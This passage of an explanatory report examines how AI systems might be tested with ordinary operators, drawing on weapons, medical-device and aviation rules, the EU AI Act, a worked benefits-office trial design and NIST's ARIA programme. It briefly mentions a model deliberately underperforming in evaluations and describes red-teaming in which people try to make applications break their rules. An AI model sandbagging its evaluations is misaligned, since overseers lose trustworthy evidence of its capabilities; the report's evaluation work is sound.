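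The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The military had cancelled or merged some of them, so staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. The office has also regained some authorised civilian posts, and GAO lists 45 for January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025.

Officers also worried that the armed services might use the faster "middle tier" purchasing pathway to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that pathway, according to GAO figures in the Warren letter. Terrill (2026) also reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. Outsiders had used those reports to learn how new weapons performed with typical users.

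None of these documents identifies a weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. GAO's warning rests largely on what the remaining staff said, who have an interest in a bigger office but also know the work best. The services still run the tests. In May 2025, former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the change might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

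The statutory definition stayed the same throughout. A government that adopted the phrase "typical users" for AI would also have to pay people to check that the users in a test were typical, and protect those checkers when they reported that a popular system had failed.

### Fifteen people from each group

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives far more detailed guidance on testing medical devices with users than any AI law gives on testing AI systems with users. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a final human factors validation test, in which people who represent the intended users work with the finished design in realistic conditions. They perform every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm.

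The FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026, mainly to update definitions and documentation. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the expectations for testing did not change. They are non-binding recommendations, but a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore them, because the FDA reviews the test results before it authorises many of the riskier devices.

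The general minimum is 15 participants, or 15 from each group if a device has several distinct groups of users. Doctors and patients are distinct groups, and so are adults and children. Installers and maintenance staff can also be distinct groups, which addresses Watson-Watt's concern for the people who maintain and repair equipment. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in the rare case where only they will use the device.

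Participants should have the same training as real users, which means none if most users will get none. If users will take a course, there should be a gap between the course and the test, because people forget what they learn. Sometimes an hour is enough, and sometimes the gap should be a day or more. Testers must not ask participants to think aloud, since people don't normally do that. The manual can be in the room if real users would have it there, but no one may tell participants to read it.

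Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to measure how often they occur. If a share *p* of users would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

| Share of users who would make the mistake | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Even if all 15 participants avoid a mistake, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. That would not reassure a manufacturer with a million customers. But the FDA wants manufacturers to watch participants closely, find out why each mistake happened, and change the design, rather than use the test to estimate an error rate. It also puts more weight on how much harm a mistake could do than on its probability, because such probabilities are so hard to estimate.

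### Use errors

The FDA calls such a mistake a *use error*. It is something a user does or fails to do that the manufacturer did not expect, that produces a result the user did not expect, and that did or could cause harm. Mistakes caused solely by a broken device don't count. The term applies regardless of who was at fault. After the session, the testers ask each participant about every error and near miss, and look for the feature of the device that led to it.

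Manufacturers can't easily blame the user after that. If people make serious errors and the manufacturer responds with a clearer manual or more training, it has to produce data showing that the new manual or training works. It may not postpone a known design fix to the next version. Serious errors can remain only if reducing them further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

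Under the FDA's approach, the Oxford participant would probably have made a use error by not saying where the stomach pain was, and the developer would have to investigate why the chatbot didn't ask. If the developer added an on-screen instruction to describe symptoms fully, it would have to test the change with at least 15 more people before treating the problem as solved.

The FDA expects companies to submit new tests of this kind for only some changes to a device. In a July 2026 town hall on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff gave two examples. A company that replaces the plain screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen should submit a full new test with users. If a company improves the algorithm of software for detecting lesions in the gut but leaves the interface unchanged, it need only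 submit a short summary and a statement that the change doesn't affect users.

That distinction is reasonable for pumps but less safe for AI, because a change to the algorithm can change how people behave even when the interface stays the same. At Penda, a new model could leave the screen unchanged but produce so many extra red pop-ups that clinicians stopped reading them. The FDA's rule covers only what the manufacturer has to submit, and the manufacturer must still validate the changed design and keep its own records. Whether anyone repeats the test with users depends on how seriously the manufacturer takes the possibility that the new algorithm will change their behavior.

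### Aircraft that ordinary pilots can fly

Aviation law instead limits how demanding an aircraft may be to fly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024), the pilot of a large aircraft must be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". This must also hold in probable emergencies, such as the sudden failure of the most critical engine. The Code's *§ 22.105 Control and maneuverability* (2025), a rule for light-sport aircraft, uses the same phrase, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors* page lists many similar provisions on take-off, landing and stability.

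That sentence doesn't require an ordinary pilot to fly the test. Experienced test pilots usually do the flying and judge whether an average colleague could cope. This works well for judging the force needed on a control column, which anyone can measure, but less well for predicting what a surprised pilot will notice and think.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and in both accidents false readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly. Flying explains that Boeing's safety assessments had assumed pilots would recognise such a fault as runaway trim, a problem they knew from training, and respond correctly.

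The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared these assumptions with what had happened. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The faulty sensor had also set off several other warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid competing alarms. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure or the other alerts it caused.

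The NTSB investigators objected to the method and did not set out to judge the crews. They pointed out that FAA guidance let manufacturers rely on such assumptions without clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including calls for safety assessments to consider the combined effect of all possible alerts and for better tools to check assumptions about pilots' responses. Aerospace America describes the aim as taking account of how the average pilot might react.

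Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots able to override it. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU had airline pilots with varying amounts of experience try the proposed training and procedures. In November, the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly and required pilots to train in a simulator first. A month later, Congress passed a law that tightened the certification of airliners and gave more weight to human factors.

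The software fault and the reliance on one sensor were engineering failures that an expert review could have caught, but the mistaken belief about pilots was a different kind of failure. Aviation already had a rule about exceptional skill and decades of experience with human factors, yet the people who certified the aircraft assumed how pilots would behave instead of observing them. AI developers can make the same mistake by writing that a "trained reviewer" will catch a model's errors.

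### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern *high-risk* systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI in products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of a high-risk system and, in doing so, to consider the deployer's technical knowledge, experience and education, "the training to be expected by the deployer", and the likely context of use. They must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance before putting it on the market. But the article doesn't require the tests to include people, let alone people with the deployer's training. A provider could test the system without any operators and address the operator's limits in the instructions.

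Article 14 comes closer, requiring providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

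Without watching people use a system, a provider would probably struggle to show convincingly whether they can oversee it effectively. In the mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists who were qualified and free to disagree with the software. A provider who looked only at their qualifications would have concluded that the oversight was sound.

Article 60 of the Act also allows a provider to test high-risk systems of the kinds the Act lists, such as those for hiring, in real-world conditions before they go on sale. The provider needs a plan and the approval of a national authority, and participants normally have to give informed consent. The test can last six months, with one possible extension of six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. These rules would suit a trial with a deployer's own staff very well, but Article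 60 does not require providers to run one.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. No provider has yet had to show that the people assigned to oversee its system are able to do so.

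### What the code of practice asks of elicitation

General-purpose models come under separate rules that have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

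The code's chapter on safety and security calls for strong elicitation, which means testers should use the best available techniques to avoid underestimating a model, such as better prompts, extra training, more computing time and additional tools. They should also guard against the model deliberately doing badly. At a minimum, elicitation should match both what realistic attackers could manage in the scenario under study and the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the same tools and surrounding software that products built on it will have.

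The first of these minimums calls for a skilled and determined person to use the model in the test, if the scenario has one. The examples given for the other concern the software around the model, though its wording might suggest ordinary operators too. A test could reproduce a hospital's entire computer system and still have an engineer typing the questions. The code lists human uplift studies among the methods that a provider may choose, so a trial with novices would count as evidence, but the code doesn't require one.

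This emphasis makes sense because the code addresses systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, where a test with weak operators could make a dangerous model look safe. The code gives little protection against the opposite error, in which a hospital expects too much of a model because of a strong laboratory result.

### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are narrower still. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It does not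 specify who should operate the model in a test or how skilled that person should be.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties specifies who must operate the AI system during a test. An auditor can criticise a developer for departing from its framework, but may have no grounds to criticise its choice of operators if the framework doesn't cover it.

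Requiring developers to describe their assessments in public could still help a little, because outsiders are likely to ask who took part, particularly if a developer claims that novices gained nothing from its model. In Zhang's survey of twelve safety policies, several developers had not described the attackers they were worried about, so outsiders could ask about that too.

### What carries over

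| Rules | Operative words | Must ordinary operators take part in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons | "typical military users" | Yes, for major programmes |
| US medical devices | "represent the population of intended users" | The FDA recommends it where a mistake could cause serious harm |
| US aircraft | "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength" | No, but the aircraft must not need an exceptional pilot |
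| EU high-risk AI | "the training to be expected by the deployer" | No, but the provider must take their training into account |

All four sets of rules depend on knowing what the product is for. An infusion pump delivers drugs, and a nurse or a patient operates it. A general-purpose model has no specific purpose. Its users may include lawyers and worried parents, and the developer can't recruit "typical users" because almost anyone can use the model for almost anything. The FDA's minimum of 15 participants per group would be absurd if a developer applied it literally. Covering 40 occupations, with separate groups for people who are new to AI and people who are used to it, would take 1,200 people. The developer may also replace the model soon after testing it, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks.

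Even a general-purpose model is deployed for particular uses. Penda gave its assistant to clinical officers in Nairobi for use during consultations, and an insurer that wants help with claims knows which clerks will use it. In such cases, the use and the operator are as well defined as they are for a pump. The EU AI Act already contains a version of this idea. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider, including the duty to think about who will operate the system.

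This is mostly right, but a deployer can't fix every problem it finds. A clinic that finds its staff ignoring the alerts can change the training or the screen. Only the developer can fix a problem in the model, and a small clinic has little influence over a large AI company. The Pentagon has more influence over its weapons suppliers because it can refuse to order more.

The reply also fails for the public chatbot, where no deployer stands between the developer and the user. Under US law, a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device, so it could matter a great deal if a developer says that its chatbot isn't a medical product. But the FDA also tells device manufacturers to consider unintended users if the manufacturer can foresee that they will use the device. AI developers are unusually well placed to foresee such use because they can study what people use their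 products for, as Anthropic already does with Claude. A developer with records like that can hardly claim that it could not foresee questions about chest pain. It could run a test with members of the public for the few common uses in which a bad answer does the most harm.

Some of the older rules don't depend on a product having a defined use. Weapons law keeps the contractor's staff out of the operational test, and an AI developer could do the same by letting outsiders choose the participants and run the sessions. A regulator could adapt the aviation rule by requiring that a chatbot give safe advice on an emergency without the user needing exceptional prompting skill, whatever else people use it for. Someone would still have to decide how much skill is exceptional, and after the 737 MAX it would be unwise to leave that decision to highly skilled users.

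## How would a test with ordinary operators be run, and what would it cost?

An organisation about to buy an AI system for its own staff is well placed to run such a test, because it knows who the operators are and what they will do. Suppose a council employs 400 people in its benefits offices. A supplier offers an assistant that works out what a person can claim, and reports that the assistant alone gets 70% of realistic cases right. The council wants to know what percentage its staff would get right using the assistant.

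### Setting up the test

The council starts by describing the job. Front-desk staff will use the assistant while a claimant sits opposite them, with about 20 minutes for each enquiry. The specialists who handle appeals won't use it, so they don't take part in the test.

The council then draws names at random from the staff list, in proportion to each office's size and to length of service. Asking for volunteers would be easier but would attract people who like new software. It also records who refuses and why, since METR's second trial of programmers lost many of the people who expected most from AI.

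Participants get the same training that all staff would get, which in this case is a 90-minute course a few days before the test. They work at their usual computers with the usual manual, in the 20 minutes they usually have. The supplier's engineers stay out of the room.

The council writes 40 cases based on old enquiries, and an actor plays the claimant. The actor mentions a partner's wages only if asked. Giving staff a written summary of each case would remove the hardest part of their job, which is getting all the relevant facts. Many people in the Oxford medical trial, for example, went wrong by leaving out facts.

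The council also has to say exactly what it will count. Mayo-Wilson (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, lists six elements of a complete definition, which fit this test well:

| Element | In the benefits test |
|---|---|
| Outcome domain | Correct advice |
| Specific measurement | Two benefits specialists mark the answer without knowing who gave it |
| Specific metric | The final answer given to the claimant |
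| Cutoff | Every entitlement named, and the weekly amount within £5 |
| Variable type | Yes or no |
| Time point | The end of the 20 minutes |

Without the cutoff, the council could wait for the results and then decide that an error of £20 a week was close enough.

Evaluators should count serious errors separately, because a system can raise the share of right answers and also make the wrong ones worse. The council classes an error as serious if the advice would make someone lose a benefit they already receive or fail to claim one worth more than £50 a week.

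Finally, it sets the pass mark and files it with its auditors before anyone sees a result. The assistant passes if it raises the staff's score by more than chance could explain and staff using it make no more than ten serious errors in 480 answers.

### Four groups, the same cases

Adding expert operators to the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend gives four groups:

- The system alone receives the full written facts of each case.
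- Expert operators use the system. Here they are 48 front-desk staff from a pilot office who have used it every day for six months.
- Ordinary operators use the system after the 90-minute course.
- Ordinary operators work without it, with the manual and benefit calculators they use now.

The council assigns ordinary staff to the last two groups at random, so any difference between them beyond chance is due to the assistant and its course. It can't assign six months' practice at random. If keen or able staff asked to join the pilot office, some of the operator gap will be due to their keenness or ability rather than their practice.

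What the gap means also depends on which experts are chosen. Welfare lawyers would probably do better than front-desk staff even without AI. Testing a fifth group, experts without the system, would show how much better. Suppose that experts scored 60% with the system and 50% without it, and ordinary staff scored 45% and 40%. Ten of the 15 points between the two groups when both use the assistant would then exist without it. The council saves money by choosing experts of the same grade as everyone else, but it is assuming that they would do no better than other staff without the system, which a fifth group would test.

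### How many people?

The number depends on the smallest difference the council wants to be able to detect. For two groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the council accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 if it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance.

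To detect a fall from 60% with experts to 45% with ordinary staff, the calculation is

*n* = 2.8² × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.15² = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225 ≈ 170.

Smaller differences quickly become expensive:

| Fall to be detected | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 94 | 156 |
| 60% to 45% | 170 | 282 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 637 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,531 | 2,534 |

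Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for misuse studies, where a missed danger matters more than a false alarm. A test of an office tool usually needs only 80%, although a council worried mainly about missing a harmful product might reasonably pay for more.

The formula assumes that each person handles one case. If each handles ten, the council needs fewer people, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one adviser are worth less than one answer from each of ten advisers. With *m* cases each and a correlation of *ρ* between one person's answers, the number of answers has to rise by a factor of

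1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten cases and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The council needs 170 × 2.8 = 476 answers per group, which 48 people can supply. If the correlation were 0.5, it would need 94 people per group, so a small trial run to estimate the correlation is worthwhile. Extra participants can't make up for a poor choice of cases. If none of the 40 cases involves a claimant with a disabled child, the test provides no evidence about such claimants.

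### Results, a repair and a second test

Suppose the results are as follows, with 480 answers in each group:

| Group | Correct advice | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 70% | 5 |
| Experts with the system | 60% | 6 |
| Ordinary staff with the system | 45% | 14 |
| Ordinary staff without it | 40% | 5 |

The supplier's figure of 70% for the system alone was accurate, but ordinary staff using the assistant scored 25 points lower. Experts using it scored 10 points lower, so the operator gap is 15 points. The council might hope to recover roughly that much through practice. Practice alone would probably not recover the other 10 points, since even the experts lost them.

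The uplift is only five points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +15. The council planned the test to detect a 15-point difference, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant slightly helps or slightly harms. The council would be wrong to announce that the assistant makes no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing* for such claims. Researchers state in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger.

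The assistant fails on both counts, since staff using it also made 14 serious errors. In nine of these, the adviser never told the assistant about a partner's income. The supplier adds a short form that asks about everyone in the household before the assistant gives any advice.

The council then tests the new version on new cases, with 96 staff who weren't in the first test. Ordinary staff score 58% with the assistant and 41% without it, an uplift of 17 points with an interval from about 7 to 27. They make four serious errors with it and five without, and the assistant passes.

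The council had allowed only one retest. A useless assistant has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in any one test of this kind. If the supplier could try ten times, the chance that the assistant would appear to help in at least one test would be 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

### Rare harms

The same test is nearly blind to rare disasters. Suppose that once in 1,000 enquiries the assistant leads an adviser to cancel a disabled person's main income by mistake. If the answers were independent, 480 of them would include at least one such case only 38% of the time. If none appeared, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/480, or 0.6%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation to the upper 95% limit when nothing has gone wrong.)

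To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the council would need about 3,000 answers. If the error already happened at that rate without the assistant, and the council wanted to detect a doubling, the sample-size formula gives about 23,500 answers per group. An error this rare would still occur about four times every working day if 400 staff each handled ten enquiries.

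No council will hire actors for 47,000 interviews, but a council can write some cases that are especially likely to trigger the error. Testing those cases shows whether the error can happen, but not how often. To learn how often it happens, the council has to keep checking after release.

### Ideal conditions and usual care

Medicine has had this problem for decades. A drug can work in a trial with hand-picked patients, expert doctors and frequent reminders, but do little in an ordinary clinic where people forget to take it. Carro and colleagues note that studies of AI with human participants typically treat the system's help as an "intervention", much as a drug trial treats a pill.

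The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished two kinds of trial in *Explanatory and Pragmatic Attitudes in Therapeutical Trials* (1967). Researchers run an *explanatory* trial to find out whether a treatment has a particular effect, with everything else controlled, and a *pragmatic* trial to find out which treatment to choose in practice. Their example was a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make it more effective. In an explanatory trial, the other patients would also wait 30 days, to isolate the drug's effect. A doctor would have no reason to impose that delay, so in a pragmatic trial the other patients would start radiotherapy at once. Patients given the drug might do better than the others in the first trial and worse in the second, and both results would be correct.

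For AI, the equivalent of the 30-day wait is any burden that a laboratory removes. Giving unassisted staff the same 20 minutes that assisted staff need isolates the quality of the advice. But if unassisted staff normally finish in 12 minutes and see more people, the council should let them do so in the test.

Schwartz and Lellouch also argued that someone who has to choose one of two treatments should focus on the chance of choosing the worse one. A test designed this way can need far fewer participants. If the council had to pick between two equally priced assistants with true success rates of 60% and 45%, and chose whichever did better in the test, 59 answers per assistant, each from a different person, would keep the chance of a wrong choice to 5%. This method doesn't suit the decision whether to buy an assistant at all, because buying one costs money and keeping the manual doesn't.

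Most trials fall somewhere between the two types. Researchers can see where by using PRECIS-2, a tool that Kirsty Loudon and colleagues published in 2015. They rate nine features of a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic): who can take part, how researchers recruit them, the setting, the staff and resources required, how freely practitioners can deliver the treatment, how freely participants can depart from it, how closely researchers follow them up, whether the main outcome matters to participants, and whether the analysis includes everyone. The ratings help researchers notice when a trial doesn't suit its purpose, so a high score isn't better in itself.

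A developer's expert-run evaluation would score close to 1 on most of these. The council's test would score well on participants and setting but badly on whether use was voluntary, because its staff knew they were supposed to use the assistant. In a real office, some would never open it. If 30% ignored it and the rest gained ten points, the average gain would be seven points. A pragmatic trial counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored the system. The Penda trials in Nairobi came much closer to usual care, since clinicians saw real patients and were free to disregard the alerts.

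### Simulated users

An AI model that plays the user costs far less than a person and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. In the Oxford medical trial, Bean and colleagues gave simulated patients the same scenarios they had given to people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition around 60% of the time, while real participants did so less than 34.5% of the time. The simulated patients' results also varied less and only weakly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with. A simulated patient has read the whole scenario and tends to report it in full sentences, so it doesn't make the omissions that caused much of the real participants' trouble.

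Simulators can improve if researchers train them on real conversations. When Chang and colleagues trained one on part of the *ChatBench* data, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual accuracy rose by more than 0.2 on questions it hadn't seen. But this training required conversations with real people, and the new questions came from the same kind of exam. There is little reason to assume that a simulator trained on exam questions would imitate a worried claimant.

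One possible standard for a simulator's accuracy comes from a related problem, using safe tasks to predict performance on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that results on the safe task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. That standard, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, is lenient because three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. A simulator that met it could help the council find crashes and confusing questions before it brings in staff, but it could not replace the 48 people in each group.

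### Usage logs and staged release

Logs of real conversations have the opposite strengths. They record real operators, possibly millions, who have their own reasons for asking. Anthropic's studies of Claude used logs to compare new and experienced users, a comparison that would have been very expensive to run as an experiment. The council's logs would quickly show how often staff left out a partner's income.

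But a log rarely contains the right answer. It doesn't show what the adviser told the claimant or would have said without the assistant. People who gave up on the system don't appear in later logs. Conversations about benefits also contain many private details, so the council needs rules on who may read them. Logs are much more useful when staff check a random sample against the facts, or when the council can link them to later appeals.

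In a staged release, a few offices get the system first. If the council chooses the order of the offices at random, those still waiting serve as a comparison group, and the release becomes a trial under usual conditions. The study of customer-support agents also used a staged release.

A staged release can catch rare harms only if someone notices them. Suppose that 40 staff handle 8,000 enquiries in the first month, and one in 1,000 ends in disaster. The council should expect eight disasters. If somebody recognises and reports only one in ten, the chance of getting at least one report is 55%. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen enquiries would give a 95% chance of finding at least one disaster, provided that the checkers recognised it.

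Staged release also exposes real claimants to the system's mistakes. It is a good second step after a test with actors, but a poor replacement for that test, especially if the mistakes cause harm that can't be undone.

### ARIA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine expert tests with ordinary users in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). ARIA doesn't certify products, but it tests each application in three ways. In *model testing*, the application answers a fixed script of questions; in *red-teaming*, people try to make it break its rules; and in *field testing*, people use it to pursue an ordinary goal. An official said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew about beforehand.

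*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were describing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. These tasks are harmless stand-ins. According to the red-teaming instructions printed by NIST (2025), a spoiler represents private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark represents any confident falsehood.

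*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming exercise in September and October 2024, which was open to any adult living in the United States. But they were competing to break the applications, so they were not acting as ordinary operators. The field testers were acting as ordinary operators, because they planned a meal or trip to suit themselves and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. They also filled in a questionnaire.

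Seven annotators examined 508 conversations from the pilot. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used some of this material to score three pairs of application and task, drawing on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for the task.

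| Type of test | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Compared with the field test, the scripted test made two applications look safer and the meal planner look much riskier. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users missed problems that annotators caught, the application handles scripted questions badly, or the script was unlike real use. The script does look odd, since one of its eight prompts is a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

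The published scores allow a rough check of the first explanation. Five of the annotators' questions were the same for the scripted and field conversations, and on those the meal planner averaged 6.30 in the script and 2.84 in the field test. Users' failure to notice problems can't explain the difference, because annotators gave both scores. The conversations themselves must have differed, though the scripted average comes from very few conversations.

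Users' opinions can still mislead. For the television application, field testers' answers produced the lowest possible score for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave the same conversations 3.26 for breaking the rules, though they also counted cases where the application withheld harmless information. Somebody who hasn't seen a series may not know that a reply has spoiled it. Marking wasn't easy for the annotators either. Before a calibration step, they couldn't decide in 111 of the 741 cases where they considered whether an application had broken a rule.

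The pilot had 19 field testers, which could be enough to show that the method works but was too few to measure an operator gap or compare products. Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the models. Every field tester used an application, so the pilot could not measure uplift either. NIST originally planned for possibly several thousand field testers, some in a control group, which would have been much closer to the four-group design.

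ARIA's future is unclear. NIST (2026) still listed it as an evaluation project in March, but in June the document page of NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* had only material from the pilot. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at a related red-teaming event in October 2024, but NIST never published the results.

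NIST has since started a different programme. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that it will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety. Its results will list scores by model, data set and task (NIST, 2026). This is closer to a conventional expert-run test. But the institute has not abandoned testing with people, because on 24 November it also published a draft guide to measuring uplift, which can't be done without them. The guide is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), where SI stands for superintelligence, and it is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

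### Money, time and consent

The obvious objection is that all this costs too much. At invented but plausible prices, the council's first test might cost:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wages for 144 staff, 5 hours each at £25 | £18,000 |
| Actors, 480 hours at £20 | £9,600 |
| Writing 40 cases, 5 hours each at £40 | £8,000 |
| Marking 1,920 answers twice, 320 hours at £40 | £12,800 |
| Design and analysis, 50 days at £400 | £20,000 |
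| Total | £68,400 |

If the assistant costs £300 a year for each of 400 staff, the test costs a little over half of the first year's £120,000 fee. That is reasonable for a tool that affects whether people can pay their rent. A five-person charity could not justify the same expense and would do better to look for a test by a similar organisation or ask the supplier to pay for one.

Published studies suggest that costs vary widely. The Oxford researchers paid £2.25 to each of 1,298 participants, about £2,900 in all, not counting the researchers' own time. METR at first paid programmers $150 an hour. In the laboratory trial of novices, 153 people could each attend for up to 156 hours, or almost 24,000 hours in total at most. According to Technical.ly, ARIA started with about 20 contributors and no full-time staff, which may help explain why its field test was so small.

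Delay is a more serious problem, because a developer may replace a model within ten weeks. But part of the long wait for published trials comes after the testing is finished. The Oxford team finished recruiting in October 2024, but its paper appeared in 2026. ARIA's red-teaming ended in October 2024, and the report came out 13 months later. A council could act on its own results without waiting for a journal to accept them. With the cases already written, it could probably test 144 people in a few weeks.

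The results will still go out of date, some faster than others. A new model can make the 45% figure obsolete immediately, but it won't make staff better at asking about a partner's income. The council can keep its unused cases secret and run the system alone on them whenever the model changes, which takes an afternoon. If the score or the style of the answers changes noticeably, the council can test another 48 ordinary staff with the system and compare them with the earlier group who worked without it. This costs far less than repeating the whole test but loses random assignment, so the council should rerun the comparison group too if benefit rules or staffing have changed.

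The ethical objections depend on who could get hurt. With actors, no claimant can lose money, and the main risk is to staff, who may fear that managers will use a poor score against them. The council should let staff refuse to take part and should give managers only group results. Once real claimants are involved, somebody has to check the advice before it takes effect, and the council must decide in advance when it would stop the test. Withholding the tool from half the staff is not necessarily unfair, because the tool may not help. In the first version of this example, the staff with the tool made 14 serious errors and the staff without it made five.
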